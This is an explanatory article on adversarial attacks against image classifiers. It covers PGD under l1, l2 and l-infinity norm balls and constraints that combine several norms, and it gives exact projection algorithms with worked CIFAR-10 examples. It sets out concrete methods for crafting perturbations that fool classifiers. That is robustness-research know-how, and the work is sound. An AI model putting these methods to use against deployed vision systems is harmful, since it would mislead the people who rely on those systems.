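# Adversarial perturbations constrained by several norm balls at once

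## Adversarial perturbations, norm balls and the single-norm attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known examples come from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs by amounts that people could barely see. Neural networks that had classified the originals correctly misclassified the altered copies, labelling every altered image in one set as an ostrich.

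Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how one measures it. Researchers usually pick a single norm, a formula for the length of a vector, and allow every perturbation up to some length. They can also require a perturbation to be small in several norms at once, for example both in total and at each pixel. Methods for these joint limits mostly extend the single-norm methods.

### Classifiers, losses and perturbations

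A classifier receives an image as a vector $x$ of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories such as cats and trucks, each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $x$ has $d = 3072$ coordinates, usually between 0 and 1. A classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ turns $x$ into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ is a single number, computed from the scores and the correct label $y$, that is high when the model does badly on $x$. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$.

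Training lowers the loss by adjusting $\theta$. An attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and raises the loss by adding a vector $\delta$, the perturbation, to $x$. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $x$. Each entry of $g$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding coordinate of $x$ increases.

### Three norms and a count

Attacks on images mostly use three norms:

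$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the l2 norm is straight-line distance, and the l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one coordinate. For example, the vector $v = (0.6, -0.3, 0.2, 0)$ has an l1 norm of 1.1, an l2 norm of 0.7 and an l-infinity norm of 0.6.

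The so-called "l0 norm" is the number of coordinates that change, which is 3 for $v$. Schmidt (2014) points out in *CPSC 540 Notes on Norms* that this is not really a norm. Doubling a vector must double its norm, but $2v$ still has three non-zero entries. The set of vectors with at most $k$ non-zero entries is also not convex. For $k=1$, it contains $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$ but not the point halfway between them, which has two non-zero entries.

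The norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. Since

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty,$$

a limit in one norm always implies some limit in the others. With 3,072 coordinates, though, the implied limit can be thousands of times looser.

### Two attack problems

An attacker can fix the ball and look for the worst point in it:

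$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

This is the maximum-loss problem. Running it on many images gives the model's robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$, the share of images that it still classifies correctly under attack. The other option is to insist on an error and look for the cheapest way to cause one:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta \text{ misclassifying } x+\delta.$$

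Szegedy and colleagues posed their attack in this minimum-norm form, with the l2 norm and a wrong label that they picked in advance.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) stresses a practical advantage of minimum-norm attacks, which is that one run gives the robust accuracy at every radius. The accuracy at a given radius is the fraction of images that needed a perturbation larger than that radius. The choice of radius affects how defences rank. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the l2 radius away from the customary one on CIFAR-10, and 17 defences moved by at least five places. Neither problem has a closed-form solution for a neural network, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that the network is robust. The smallest perturbation that an attack finds is only an upper bound on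 the smallest that exists.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard method for the maximum-loss problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, since the attacker maximizes the loss). Each step has two parts, both of which depend on the norm. A short move $s$ raises the loss by about $\langle g, s\rangle$, its inner product with the gradient $g$, so the attacker takes the move of length $\alpha$ that maximizes this product. This move may leave the ball, so the attacker then projects the resulting point $u$, replacing it with the nearest point of the ball in Euclidean distance.

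| Ball | Steepest-ascent move | Projection of $u$ when it lies outside radius $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | clip every coordinate to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ |
| l2 | $\alpha\, g / \lVert g\rVert_2$ | rescale to $\varepsilon\, u / \lVert u\rVert_2$ |
| l1 | $\pm\alpha$ on the one coordinate where $\lvert g_i\rvert$ is largest, with the sign of $g_i$ | shrink every magnitude by the same $\eta$, stopping at zero |

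Only the l1 projection takes any work, because one has to find $\eta$. Sort the magnitudes of $u$ into $\gamma_1 \ge \gamma_2 \ge \dots \ge \gamma_d$. Let $\rho$ be the largest $j$ for which $\gamma_j$ exceeds $\frac{1}{j}\left(\sum_{r\le j}\gamma_r - \varepsilon\right)$, and set

$$\eta = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\sum_{r\le\rho}\gamma_r - \varepsilon\Big).$$

The sort dominates the cost, which grows as $d \log d$.

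The three projections change $v$ in different ways. Clipping it to an l-infinity radius of 0.25 gives $(0.25, -0.25, 0.2, 0)$, which shrinks the two largest entries to nearly the size of the third. Projecting it onto an l2 ball of radius 0.35 halves every entry, giving $(0.3, -0.15, 0.1, 0)$. For an l1 ball of radius 0.5, the algorithm finds $\eta = 0.2$ and returns $(0.4, -0.1, 0, 0)$, so the first entry stays large and the third becomes zero.

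In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single l-infinity step of length $\varepsilon$ from the clean image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead took many smaller steps from random starting points inside the ball, which is the form of PGD most people now know.

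In the l1 version, the steepest-ascent step changes only one coordinate out of thousands, so an attack of fifty steps would make little progress. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, therefore spread each step over a randomly chosen number of coordinates between 5 and 20. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, start with a fifth of all coordinates and make the steps sparser as the attack proceeds.

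PGD can miss the strongest perturbation because the loss of a neural network is not concave in $\delta$, so the climb can end on a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found the final losses tightly bunched. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Attacks that don't rely on gradients can, however. Maini and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier trained against l-infinity attacks. It kept 68.8% accuracy under l2 PGD of radius 2, but only 18.2% under the boundary attack, which uses only the model's decisions. PGD was the weaker attack here because the classifier's gradients no longer pointed in useful directions.

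### Dual norms

Suppose the gradient $g$ happens to equal $v$. The best l-infinity move of length $\alpha$ is then $\alpha(1, -1, 1, 0)$, and it raises the loss by about $1.1\alpha$. The best l2 move gains $0.7\alpha$ and the best l1 move $0.6\alpha$. These factors are the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms of $v$, in that order, and this is no coincidence. Every norm has a dual norm,

$$\|g\|_* = \max\{\langle g, s\rangle : \|s\| \le 1\},$$

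the largest inner product of $g$ with any element of the unit ball. The dual of l-infinity is l1, the dual of l1 is l-infinity, and l2 is its own dual. Taking the dual twice returns the original norm, as El Ghaoui, in *Hyper-Textbook*, notes. For other exponents the pairs satisfy $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and Hölder's inequality, $|\langle g, s\rangle| \le \|g\|_q \|s\|_p$, expresses the same relation.

Dual norms also solve the minimum-norm problem for a linear model. Suppose a wrong class scores 0.66 below the right one, and the difference between their scores has gradient $v$. The smallest perturbation that closes the gap has size 0.66 divided by the dual norm of $v$, which is 0.6 in l-infinity, about 0.94 in l2, and 1.1 in l1. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) turned this formula into an attack on neural networks by treating them as locally linear. Pintor and colleagues use the formula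 to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, and so how large a ball to search next.

### Adversarial training

The most durable defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over weights and perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack on each training example, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. In practice, one runs PGD on a batch of images, holds the resulting perturbations fixed, and takes a gradient step in $\theta$. Danskin's theorem, a classical result on the gradient of a maximum, justifies holding the perturbations fixed when $\delta$ is an exact maximiser. PGD does not find an exact maximiser, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, as Maini and colleagues concede, but the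 procedure still works fairly well.

In 2017 the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 46% accurate against their strongest PGD attack. Four years of better attacks lowered that only to 44.0%, according to Pintor and colleagues, and a later network also trained on unlabelled images kept 59.5%. The robustness gained from this training is specific to the norm ball used. When Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity attacks of radius 0.03, it was 50.7% accurate under those attacks but 16.0% accurate under l1 attacks of radius 12.

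### What a single norm leaves open

For CIFAR-10 the usual radii are 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity. An l1 budget of 12 allows an attacker to change every coordinate by about 1/255, which nobody would see, or to turn four whole pixels from black to white. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) point out in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that the budget limits the total change but not how it is distributed.

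An l-infinity limit has the opposite gap, because it keeps each change small but allows every coordinate to change at once. At 8/255, a perturbation of all 3,072 coordinates can reach an l1 norm of about 96, eight times the usual budget, and an l2 norm of 1.7, more than three times the usual one. Attackers use this freedom, since the step $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ shifts every coordinate whose gradient isn't zero. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, considered this an unrealistic model of changes to real images. They also criticized l0 attacks, which don't limit the size of each change. One of their l0 attacks altered only 0.04% of an image's pixels, but the altered pixels were easy to see.

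The choice of norm does not always matter much. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), which used attacks to probe image networks as models of the human visual system, reported nearly the same results with l2 and l-infinity limits (correlation 0.97). But l2 and l-infinity attacks both tend to spread their changes widely, so one would expect them to agree with each other more than with l1 attacks.

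A harder objection is that norms may be the wrong measure altogether. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed images to 399 people. Changing about 4% of the pixels in pictures of digits, a small l0 distance by the standards of the time, reduced people's accuracy to 3%. The researchers designed those changes to fool humans, which ordinary attacks don't try to do, so the result shows what the limit permits rather than what typical attacks produce. Conversely, they pointed out that a slightly rotated or shifted picture of a dog still looks like the same dog, even though its l2 distance from the original can exceed 15. Requiring a perturbation to lie in several balls at once can help with the first problem, because it removes perturbations from the allowed set, but it can't help with the second, because the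 rotated or shifted picture was already outside every one of these balls.

Image attacks nearly always have a second constraint, because pixel values must stay in the box, the range from 0 to 1. Each $\delta_i$ must therefore lie between $-x_i$ and $1 - x_i$. Szegedy and colleagues already included this condition in 2013. It is easy to overlook because it seldom matters much for small l2 or l-infinity radii, but it does matter for l1. The l1 solution to the linear example above adds 1.1 to a single coordinate, and no valid pixel can move that far. Maini and colleagues found that l1 PGD could get stuck repeatedly pushing a pixel already at the edge of its range, so they excluded such coordinates from the ascent step. Croce and Hein argue in *Mind the Box* that the true allowed set for an l1 attack on images is the intersection of the ball and the box, and that earlier attacks were weaker because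 they handled this intersection only approximately. The box already limits each coordinate's change to at most 1 in an ordinary l1 attack on images, though this cap is very loose.

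## What it means to satisfy several norm limits at once

A joint constraint requires a single perturbation to lie in several norm balls at once, that is, in their intersection. With a budget $B$ on the total change and a cap $c$ on the change to each coordinate, the allowed set is

$$S(B,c) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_1 \le B \ \text{ and } \ \|\delta\|_\infty \le c\}.$$

For images, Shirian and colleagues add the box as a third condition. The intersection of convex sets is convex, so the point halfway between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. Without the box, $S(B,c)$ is the unit ball of a single norm, the larger of $\|\delta\|_1/B$ and $\|\delta\|_\infty/c$.

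### Intersection, union, hull and sum

Two norm balls can be combined in several other ways, which give attackers very different amounts of freedom. In two dimensions, with $B = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, the l1 ball is a diamond whose tips lie 1.5 from the centre along each axis, and the l-infinity ball is a square with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. The corners of each shape stick out through the sides of the other.

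| Set | Members | Shape | Area | A member that the sets above lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | points in both balls | octagon with corners such as $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ | 3.5 | |
| Union | points in at least one ball | eight-pointed star | 5 | $(1.5, 0)$ |
| Convex hull of the union | weighted averages of a point from each ball | octagon with corners such as $(1.5, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ | 6 | $(1.25, 0.5)$ |
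| Sum | a point from one ball plus a point from the other | octagon with corners such as $(2.5, 1)$ and $(1, 2.5)$ | 20.5 | $(2.5, 1)$ |

Most research on robustness to several norms uses the union of the norm balls. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) let the attacker choose a different ball for each image, and count the model as wrong if an attack from any of the balls succeeds. Researchers often describe a model that withstands these attacks as robust to several norms "simultaneously". This is easy to misread, because the model has to withstand perturbations from every ball, but each perturbation has to fit in only one. Croce and Hein (2021) also point out in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* that the union of two balls is not convex unless one contains the other.

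The convex hull fills in the notches of the star, and some of its points break both limits. For example, $(1.25, 0.5)$, which is halfway between $(1.5, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, has an l1 norm of 1.75 and an l-infinity norm of 1.25. The hull matters because a linear classifier that is correct on both balls is also correct on the whole hull. If both balls lie on the correct side of its flat boundary, so does every average of their points. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) used linear classifiers to derive robustness guarantees. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 12 in l1 and 8/255 in l-infinity, the largest l2 ball that fits in the union has a radius of about 0.22, while the hull contains one of radius 0.61. A linear model that is robust in the l1 and l-infinity balls is therefore also robust at the usual l2 radius of 0.5, without any l2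 training. It is only a conjecture that the same holds for neural networks.

The sum is much larger because the attacker can use both limits in full and add the two perturbations. Statisticians use this form to describe a signal made of different kinds of parts. In *High Dimensional Structured Superposition Models*, Gu and Banerjee (2017) estimate an unknown vector as $\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_k$, where each part has its own norm and its own limit. One part might be sparse and another might be a low-rank matrix. No limit applies directly to the total. With the CIFAR-10 values, the sum of the two balls contains perturbations with an l1 norm of about 108, nine times the l1 limit.

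### Penalties on several norms

An attacker can also put a price on each norm instead of a limit. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, borrowed the elastic net, a mixture of l1 and squared l2 penalties that statisticians use to select variables. Their attack minimises

$$\lambda\, h(x+\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $h$ measures how far the score of the attacker's chosen wrong class falls short of the highest other score. Each iteration takes a gradient step on $h$ and the squared l2 term. It then shrinks the change to every coordinate by $\beta$, sets changes smaller than $\beta$ to zero, and clips the image to the box. The attack tries nine values of $\lambda$ for each image and keeps the least distorted success.

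A penalty lets the attacker offset a large value of one norm with a small value of another. On handwritten digits, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 cut the average l1 norm of the perturbations from 22.6 to 13.6, but raised the average l2 norm from 1.95 to 2.40 and the average l-infinity norm from 0.51 to 0.85. The attack succeeded on every image at both settings. On CIFAR-10, with $\beta = 0.001$, the average l1 norm was 8.2, well within the usual limit, but the average l-infinity norm was about 25/255, three times the usual limit.

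The two-dimensional example shows why fixed weights on the norms cannot reproduce a pair of limits. The set of perturbations for which $\|\delta\|_1/1.5 + \|\delta\|_\infty$ is at most 2 contains the whole intersection, but also $(1.2, 0)$, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Lowering the total to 1 guarantees that both limits hold, but the set then covers less than a third of the intersection's area. For some problems, certain weights lead to the same solution as the limits, but they depend on the image and the attacker has to search for them.

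### Robustness to one ball and to the intersection

The intersection of the norm balls lies inside each ball, so the highest loss in the intersection can't exceed the highest loss in any of the balls. If a model withstands every perturbation in one of the balls, it also withstands every perturbation in the intersection.

The converse is false. The linear classifier from the previous section is robust everywhere in the intersection of two balls but not in either ball alone. Its score gap is 0.66, and the gradient of the gap is $v = (0.6, -0.3, 0.2, 0)$. An attacker with an l1 budget of 1.2 puts all of it on the first coordinate and gains 0.72, which is enough to cause an error. An attacker with a cap of 0.7 per coordinate moves every useful coordinate by that amount and gains 0.77, which is also enough. An attacker bound by both limits does best by moving the first coordinate by 0.7 and the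 second by the remaining 0.5, but this gains only 0.57, which is too little to cause an error.

*Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* makes a related point about defences.

That 2019 paper observes that a perfect defence against l-infinity attacks is certain to stop an l2 perturbation only if the perturbation also lies in the l-infinity ball. How often this happens depends on the dimension. In two dimensions, a disc and a square of equal area overlap over about 91% of that area. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that, for l2 and l-infinity balls of equal volume, the shared fraction goes to zero as the dimension grows.

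The theorem requires the balls to have equal volumes, but they don't at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. A random point in the l2 ball of radius 0.5 has coordinates with a standard deviation of about 0.009. The l-infinity limit of 8/255 is about 3.5 times that, so roughly a fifth of the l2 ball lies inside the l-infinity ball. A random point in the l-infinity ball has an l2 norm of about 1, twice the l2 limit, so almost none of the l-infinity ball lies inside the l2 ball.

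Attackers don't choose points at random, so volume is a poor guide to what they will find. In *Provable robustness*, Croce and Hein attacked normally trained models and found that none of the adversarial examples from l1 attacks lay in the l-infinity ball, and none from l-infinity attacks lay in the l1 ball. Each attack had to satisfy only one limit, so this result doesn't show that the intersection is safe. Shirian and colleagues later found many successful perturbations that satisfied both an l1 budget and a tight cap.

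Tightening a limit shrinks the allowed set, so it can't raise the true worst-case loss. Measured attack success can still rise, because real attacks search imperfectly and may search a smaller set better.

### When a limit is redundant

A limit is redundant, or idle, if the other limits already imply it. With $d$ coordinates and a cap of $c$, the l1 norm can't exceed $dc$, so a budget of $B \ge dc$ excludes nothing. If $B < dc$, the perturbation that changes every coordinate by $c$ satisfies the cap and breaks the budget, so the threshold is exact. In the other direction, no single change can exceed the total, so the cap is idle if $c \ge B$. If $c < B$, a change of $B$ to one coordinate satisfies the budget and breaks the cap. Both limits therefore matter exactly when

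$$c < B < dc.$$

For an l2 radius $r$ with a cap, the same reasoning gives $c < r < \sqrt{d}\,c$. The upper threshold is lower because $d$ changes of size $c$ have an l2 norm of only $\sqrt{d}\,c$. In general, for radii $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_q$ with $p < q$, Croce and Hein give the condition $\varepsilon_q < \varepsilon_p < d^{1/p - 1/q}\,\varepsilon_q$.

The box does not change the threshold $dc$ for caps up to 0.5, because every pixel value can move by at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

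A limit that isn't redundant may still be inactive at the worst perturbation of a particular image. For example, if only $k$ entries of a linear model's gradient are nonzero, the attacker gains nothing by changing the other coordinates, so a budget above $kc$ doesn't help.

### The usual CIFAR-10 limits

With $d = 3072$ and the usual radii, every pair of limits is well inside the range where both matter:

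| Pair of limits | Range in which both matter | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| l1 budget $B$, with a cap of 8/255 | $0.031 < B < 96.4$ | 12 |
| l2 radius $r$, with a cap of 8/255 | $0.031 < r < 1.74$ | 0.5 |
| l1 budget $B$, with an l2 radius of 0.5 | $0.5 < B < 27.7$ | 12 |

Without a cap on each coordinate, an attacker can reach the l1 limit of 12 by changing only 12 coordinates. With a cap of 8/255, reaching it takes at least $12 \div (8/255) = 382.5$, so 383 coordinates, or about an eighth of the image. The perturbation reaches the l2 limit sooner. If $k$ coordinates change by 8/255 each, the l2 norm is $\sqrt{k} \times 8/255$, which reaches 0.5 at about $k = 254$, when the l1 norm is only about 8.

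An attacker who must satisfy all three limits can still reach the l1 limit of 12, but must spread the perturbation over more coordinates. The l1 norm of a vector with $k$ non-zero entries is at most $\sqrt{k}$ times its l2 norm, so with an l2 limit of 0.5, $k$ must be at least $(12/0.5)^2 = 576$. Changing 576 coordinates by about 5.3/255 each reaches both the l1 and l2 limits and keeps each change below the cap.

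With three limits, checking them in pairs is not enough to find the redundant ones. For any vector,

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i |\delta_i|\,|\delta_i| \le \|\delta\|_\infty \|\delta\|_1,$$

so the l1 budget and the cap together keep the l2 norm below $\sqrt{12 \times 8/255} \approx 0.614$. An l2 radius of 0.7 would pass both pairwise tests and still exclude nothing.

### Forms of joint constraint in use

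The simplest form limits the l1 or l2 norm of the whole perturbation and caps the change to every coordinate at the same value. Shirian and colleagues use the l1 version. A count of changed pixels can replace the norm, so that the attacker may change at most $k$ pixels, each by at most $c$. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein count a pixel once, however many of its three colour channels change.

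The cap can also vary across the image. A small change that is easy to see in a clear sky may be hard to see in grass. Croce and Hein therefore measured how much each pixel differs from its immediate neighbours, horizontally and vertically, and used the smaller of the two variations to set the cap. The cap is zero in uniform regions and along perfectly straight horizontal or vertical edges, where changes would stand out. In greyscale images, each coordinate has its own cap. In colour images, one number controls all three channels of a pixel, so the attacker can make the pixel brighter or darker but has little freedom to change its colour.

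Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, instead draw the caps at random, with a mean of 12/255 and a standard deviation of 2/255, and give the three channels of each pixel the same cap. Random caps test how well an attacker can distribute a limited budget, but they don't reflect what people can see. The budget $B$ allows an average change of 4/255 per coordinate, or a total of about 48 on CIFAR-10, which is four times the usual l1 budget. It would be redundant if $B \ge \sum_i E_i$, where $E_i$ is the cap on coordinate $i$. Here it is about a third of that sum, so using all of it requires changing at least about a quarter of the coordinates.

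Limits can also apply to groups of coordinates, such as pixels or patches, alongside a limit on the whole image. For example, the perturbation might be limited to an l1 norm of $B$ overall and an l2 norm of $r_g$ within each group $g$ of $n_g$ coordinates. Each group's l1 norm is then at most $\sqrt{n_g}\,r_g$, so the overall limit is redundant if $B$ is at least the sum of these bounds over all groups.

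### Affine attacks

Tramèr and Boneh's affine attack combines two norms in a way that resembles a joint constraint but allows more perturbations than either ball alone. The attacker picks a $t$ between 0 and 1 and adds a perturbation from the first ball, scaled by $t$, to one from the second, scaled by $1-t$. The set of all such perturbations is the convex hull of the union of the two balls.

With the usual CIFAR-10 radii and $t = 1/2$, the attacker could change a few coordinates by a total of 6 and also change every coordinate by 4/255. The resulting perturbation would have an l1 norm of about 54, above the limit of 12, and would also exceed the per-coordinate cap of 8/255.

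Tramèr and Boneh proved that the extra freedom is useless against a linear classifier. If $a$ and $b$ are perturbations from the two balls and $w$ is the direction that lowers the correct class's score, then

$$\langle w,\, ta + (1-t)b\rangle = t\langle w, a\rangle + (1-t)\langle w, b\rangle,$$

which is at most the larger of $\langle w, a\rangle$ and $\langle w, b\rangle$. One of the two pure attacks always does at least as well as the mixture.

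Tramèr and Boneh tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against the union of an l-infinity ball of radius 4/255 and an l1 ball of radius about 7.8. On 1,000 test images, its accuracy was 61.1% against the union and 58.0% against affine attacks. They considered this consistent with the linear theory, which is roughly fair, although the theory predicts no drop. Mixing l-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts reduced another network's accuracy much more, from 65.7% to 56.0%. The proof for two norm balls doesn't cover such mixtures, and they showed that these can be stronger even against a linear classifier.

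### The Multiple Perturbation Attack

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) assigns a norm to each coordinate separately. Each iteration computes the steepest-ascent steps for l1, l2 and l-infinity, and a short inner optimisation learns which of the three to use at each coordinate. This sorts the coordinates into three groups, and the attack projects each group onto the ball of its norm. On CIFAR-10, the radii are 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 0.03 for l-infinity.

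Each norm limit applies only to its own group of coordinates, not to the whole perturbation. The l1 group can use its full budget of 12 while 2,000 coordinates in the l-infinity group add another 60 to the total l1 norm. If all coordinates are in the same group, the attack reduces to a single-norm attack, so the allowed set contains the union of the three balls. It also lies inside their sum.

The published image-quality figures confirm that the perturbations exceed the usual limits. Tran and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.4 decibels on CIFAR-10. For images with a maximum value of 1, this ratio depends only on the l2 norm and the number of coordinates, and 32.4 decibels corresponds to an l2 norm of about 1.3. The l2 attacks in the same comparison have a ratio of 40.9 decibels, which corresponds to about 0.5.

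This makes the attack's success rates hard to compare with those of single-norm attacks. The attack reduced accuracy to 26.0% against a network trained on the union with the method of Maini and colleagues. The strongest single-norm attack, the l-infinity version of AutoAttack (a standard collection of strong attacks), reduced it to 44.1%. The larger allowed set could explain some or all of that gap. A closer baseline would count an image as broken if any of the single-norm attacks succeeded on it.

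The new attack reduced the accuracy of three networks trained only for l-infinity robustness to about 21%, while the l1 version of AutoAttack reduced it to between 7% and 11%. The new attack's allowed set includes the entire l1 ball, so a perfect search would have done at least as well as AutoAttack. Tran and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory to support their way of combining norms. To impose a joint constraint, they would have to project the whole perturbation onto the intersection of the three balls instead of projecting each group onto its own ball.

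## Projecting a perturbation onto the region shared by several balls

PGD works under several limits at once if each projection returns the nearest perturbation that satisfies all of them. The gradient step can stay as it is. For the limits most common in image attacks, this joint projection takes little more computation than projecting onto a single ball.

### A budget, a cap and the box

Let $v$ be the perturbation that the gradient step proposes. The cap and the box together confine each coordinate to an interval from $\ell_i = \max(-c, -x_i)$ to $u_i = \min(c, 1-x_i)$. With a cap of 0.2, for example, a pixel of value 0.9 can fall by 0.2 but can rise by only 0.1. The projection solves

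$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\|z-v\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z\|_1 \le B,\ \ \ell_i \le z_i \le u_i.$$

Only the budget ties the coordinates together. If we replace it with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on each unit of l1 norm, the problem splits into $d$ separate problems with one variable each:

$$\min_{\ell_i \le z_i \le u_i}\ \tfrac12(z_i - v_i)^2 + \lambda|z_i|.$$

Ignoring the interval, the best $z_i$ is $v_i$ moved towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero if it gets there. Statisticians call this soft thresholding. The function being minimised rises steadily on both sides of its minimum, so if the minimum lies outside the interval, the best allowed value is the nearer end. The solution is therefore a soft threshold followed by a clip:

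$$z_i(\lambda) = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{sign}(v_i)\max(|v_i|-\lambda,\,0),\ \ell_i,\ u_i\big).$$

Shirian and colleagues use this formula in their capped attacks and find $\lambda$ by bisection. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the size of any coordinate, so the l1 norm of $z(\lambda)$ never rises. The norm also changes continuously and reaches zero when $\lambda$ equals the largest $|v_i|$. If clipping alone leaves the norm above $B$, some $\lambda$ between 0 and the largest $|v_i|$ therefore brings it to exactly $B$.

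That point is the projection. For any other allowed $z'$,

$$\tfrac12\|z'-v\|_2^2 \ \ge\ \tfrac12\|z'-v\|_2^2 + \lambda(\|z'\|_1 - B) \ \ge\ \tfrac12\|z(\lambda)-v\|_2^2 + \lambda(\|z(\lambda)\|_1 - B) \ =\ \tfrac12\|z(\lambda)-v\|_2^2.$$

The first inequality holds because $z'$ is within the budget, the second because $z(\lambda)$ minimises the penalised objective, and the equality because $z(\lambda)$ uses exactly $B$.

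The whole algorithm is short:

1. Clip every $v_i$ to its interval. If the result is within the budget, return it.
2. Set a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of $\max_i |v_i|$ for $\lambda$.
3. Compute $z(\lambda)$ at the midpoint. If its l1 norm exceeds $B$, make the midpoint the new lower bound; otherwise make it the new upper bound.
4. After a fixed number of repetitions, return $z(\lambda)$ at the upper bound, which is always within the budget.

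Each repetition takes one pass over the $d$ coordinates, and thirty of them narrow the range for $\lambda$ by a factor of a billion.

Sorting gives the exact projection, with no tolerance. Let $m_i$ be the furthest that coordinate $i$ can move in the direction of $v_i$. As $\lambda$ rises, the coordinate leaves its limit at $\lambda = |v_i| - m_i$ and reaches zero at $\lambda = |v_i|$. Between these breakpoints, the l1 norm is linear in $\lambda$. Croce and Hein sort all $2d$ breakpoints, go through them in order until the norm falls below the l1 radius, and solve one linear equation on the last interval. The running time grows as $d\log d$, as it does for the l1 ball alone. They wrote the method for a ball and the box, but it also works with a cap on each coordinate, which only makes some of the $m_i$ smaller.

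For the vector $v = (0.6, -0.3, 0.2, 0)$ from earlier, with an l1 budget of 0.5, a cap of 0.25 and no box, clipping gives $(0.25, -0.25, 0.2, 0)$, whose l1 norm of 0.7 exceeds the budget. The correct threshold is $\lambda = 0.125$, which gives the projection $(0.25, -0.175, 0.075, 0)$. Without the cap, the same budget gave $\lambda = 0.2$ and $(0.4, -0.1, 0, 0)$. The cap reduces the first coordinate by 0.15, and the lower threshold adds that amount to the magnitudes of the second and third.

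The projected point is unique, but more than one value of the multiplier $\lambda$ may produce it. For $v = (3,1)$, $B = 1$ and $c = 1$, every $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 gives $(1, 0)$, so bisection can stop at any value in that range.

The same pair of limits appears in experiment selection. In *On Computationally Tractable Selection of Experiments in Measurement-Constrained Regression Models*, Wang, Yu and Singh (2017) choose $k$ experiments from a pool of $n$ by first giving each experiment a weight between 0 and 1, with a total of at most $k$. Their objective is convex, so projected gradient descent provably finds the best weights. Attacks on neural networks lack this guarantee and can end at a local maximum even with an equally exact projection.

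### Projecting onto one set after another

Applying the familiar projections in turn, without searching for $\lambda$, gives a point that satisfies every limit but is often not the nearest allowed point. It satisfies every limit because each of these projections moves coordinates towards zero without changing their signs, and so cannot break a limit that already holds.

Take $v = (3, 1)$ with an l1 budget of 2 and a cap of 1 on each entry. Projecting onto the l1 ball subtracts 1 from each entry and gives $(2, 0)$, which the cap then cuts to $(1, 0)$. The exact projection is $(1, 1)$, which is closer to $v$ (a distance of 2 instead of 2.24) and uses the whole budget instead of half. The l1 step counts the part of the first entry above the cap against the budget, even though the cap would remove it anyway. As a result, it subtracts too much and reduces the second entry to 0.

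Applying the cap first happens to work here, but it fails if the l1 budget is 1.5. The cap turns $(3,1)$ into $(1,1)$, and the l1 projection then subtracts 0.25 from each entry, giving $(0.75, 0.75)$. The exact answer is $(1, 0.5)$, with $\lambda = 0.5$. Clipping first makes the two entries equal, so the l1 projection can't take into account that the first was three times as large after the gradient step.

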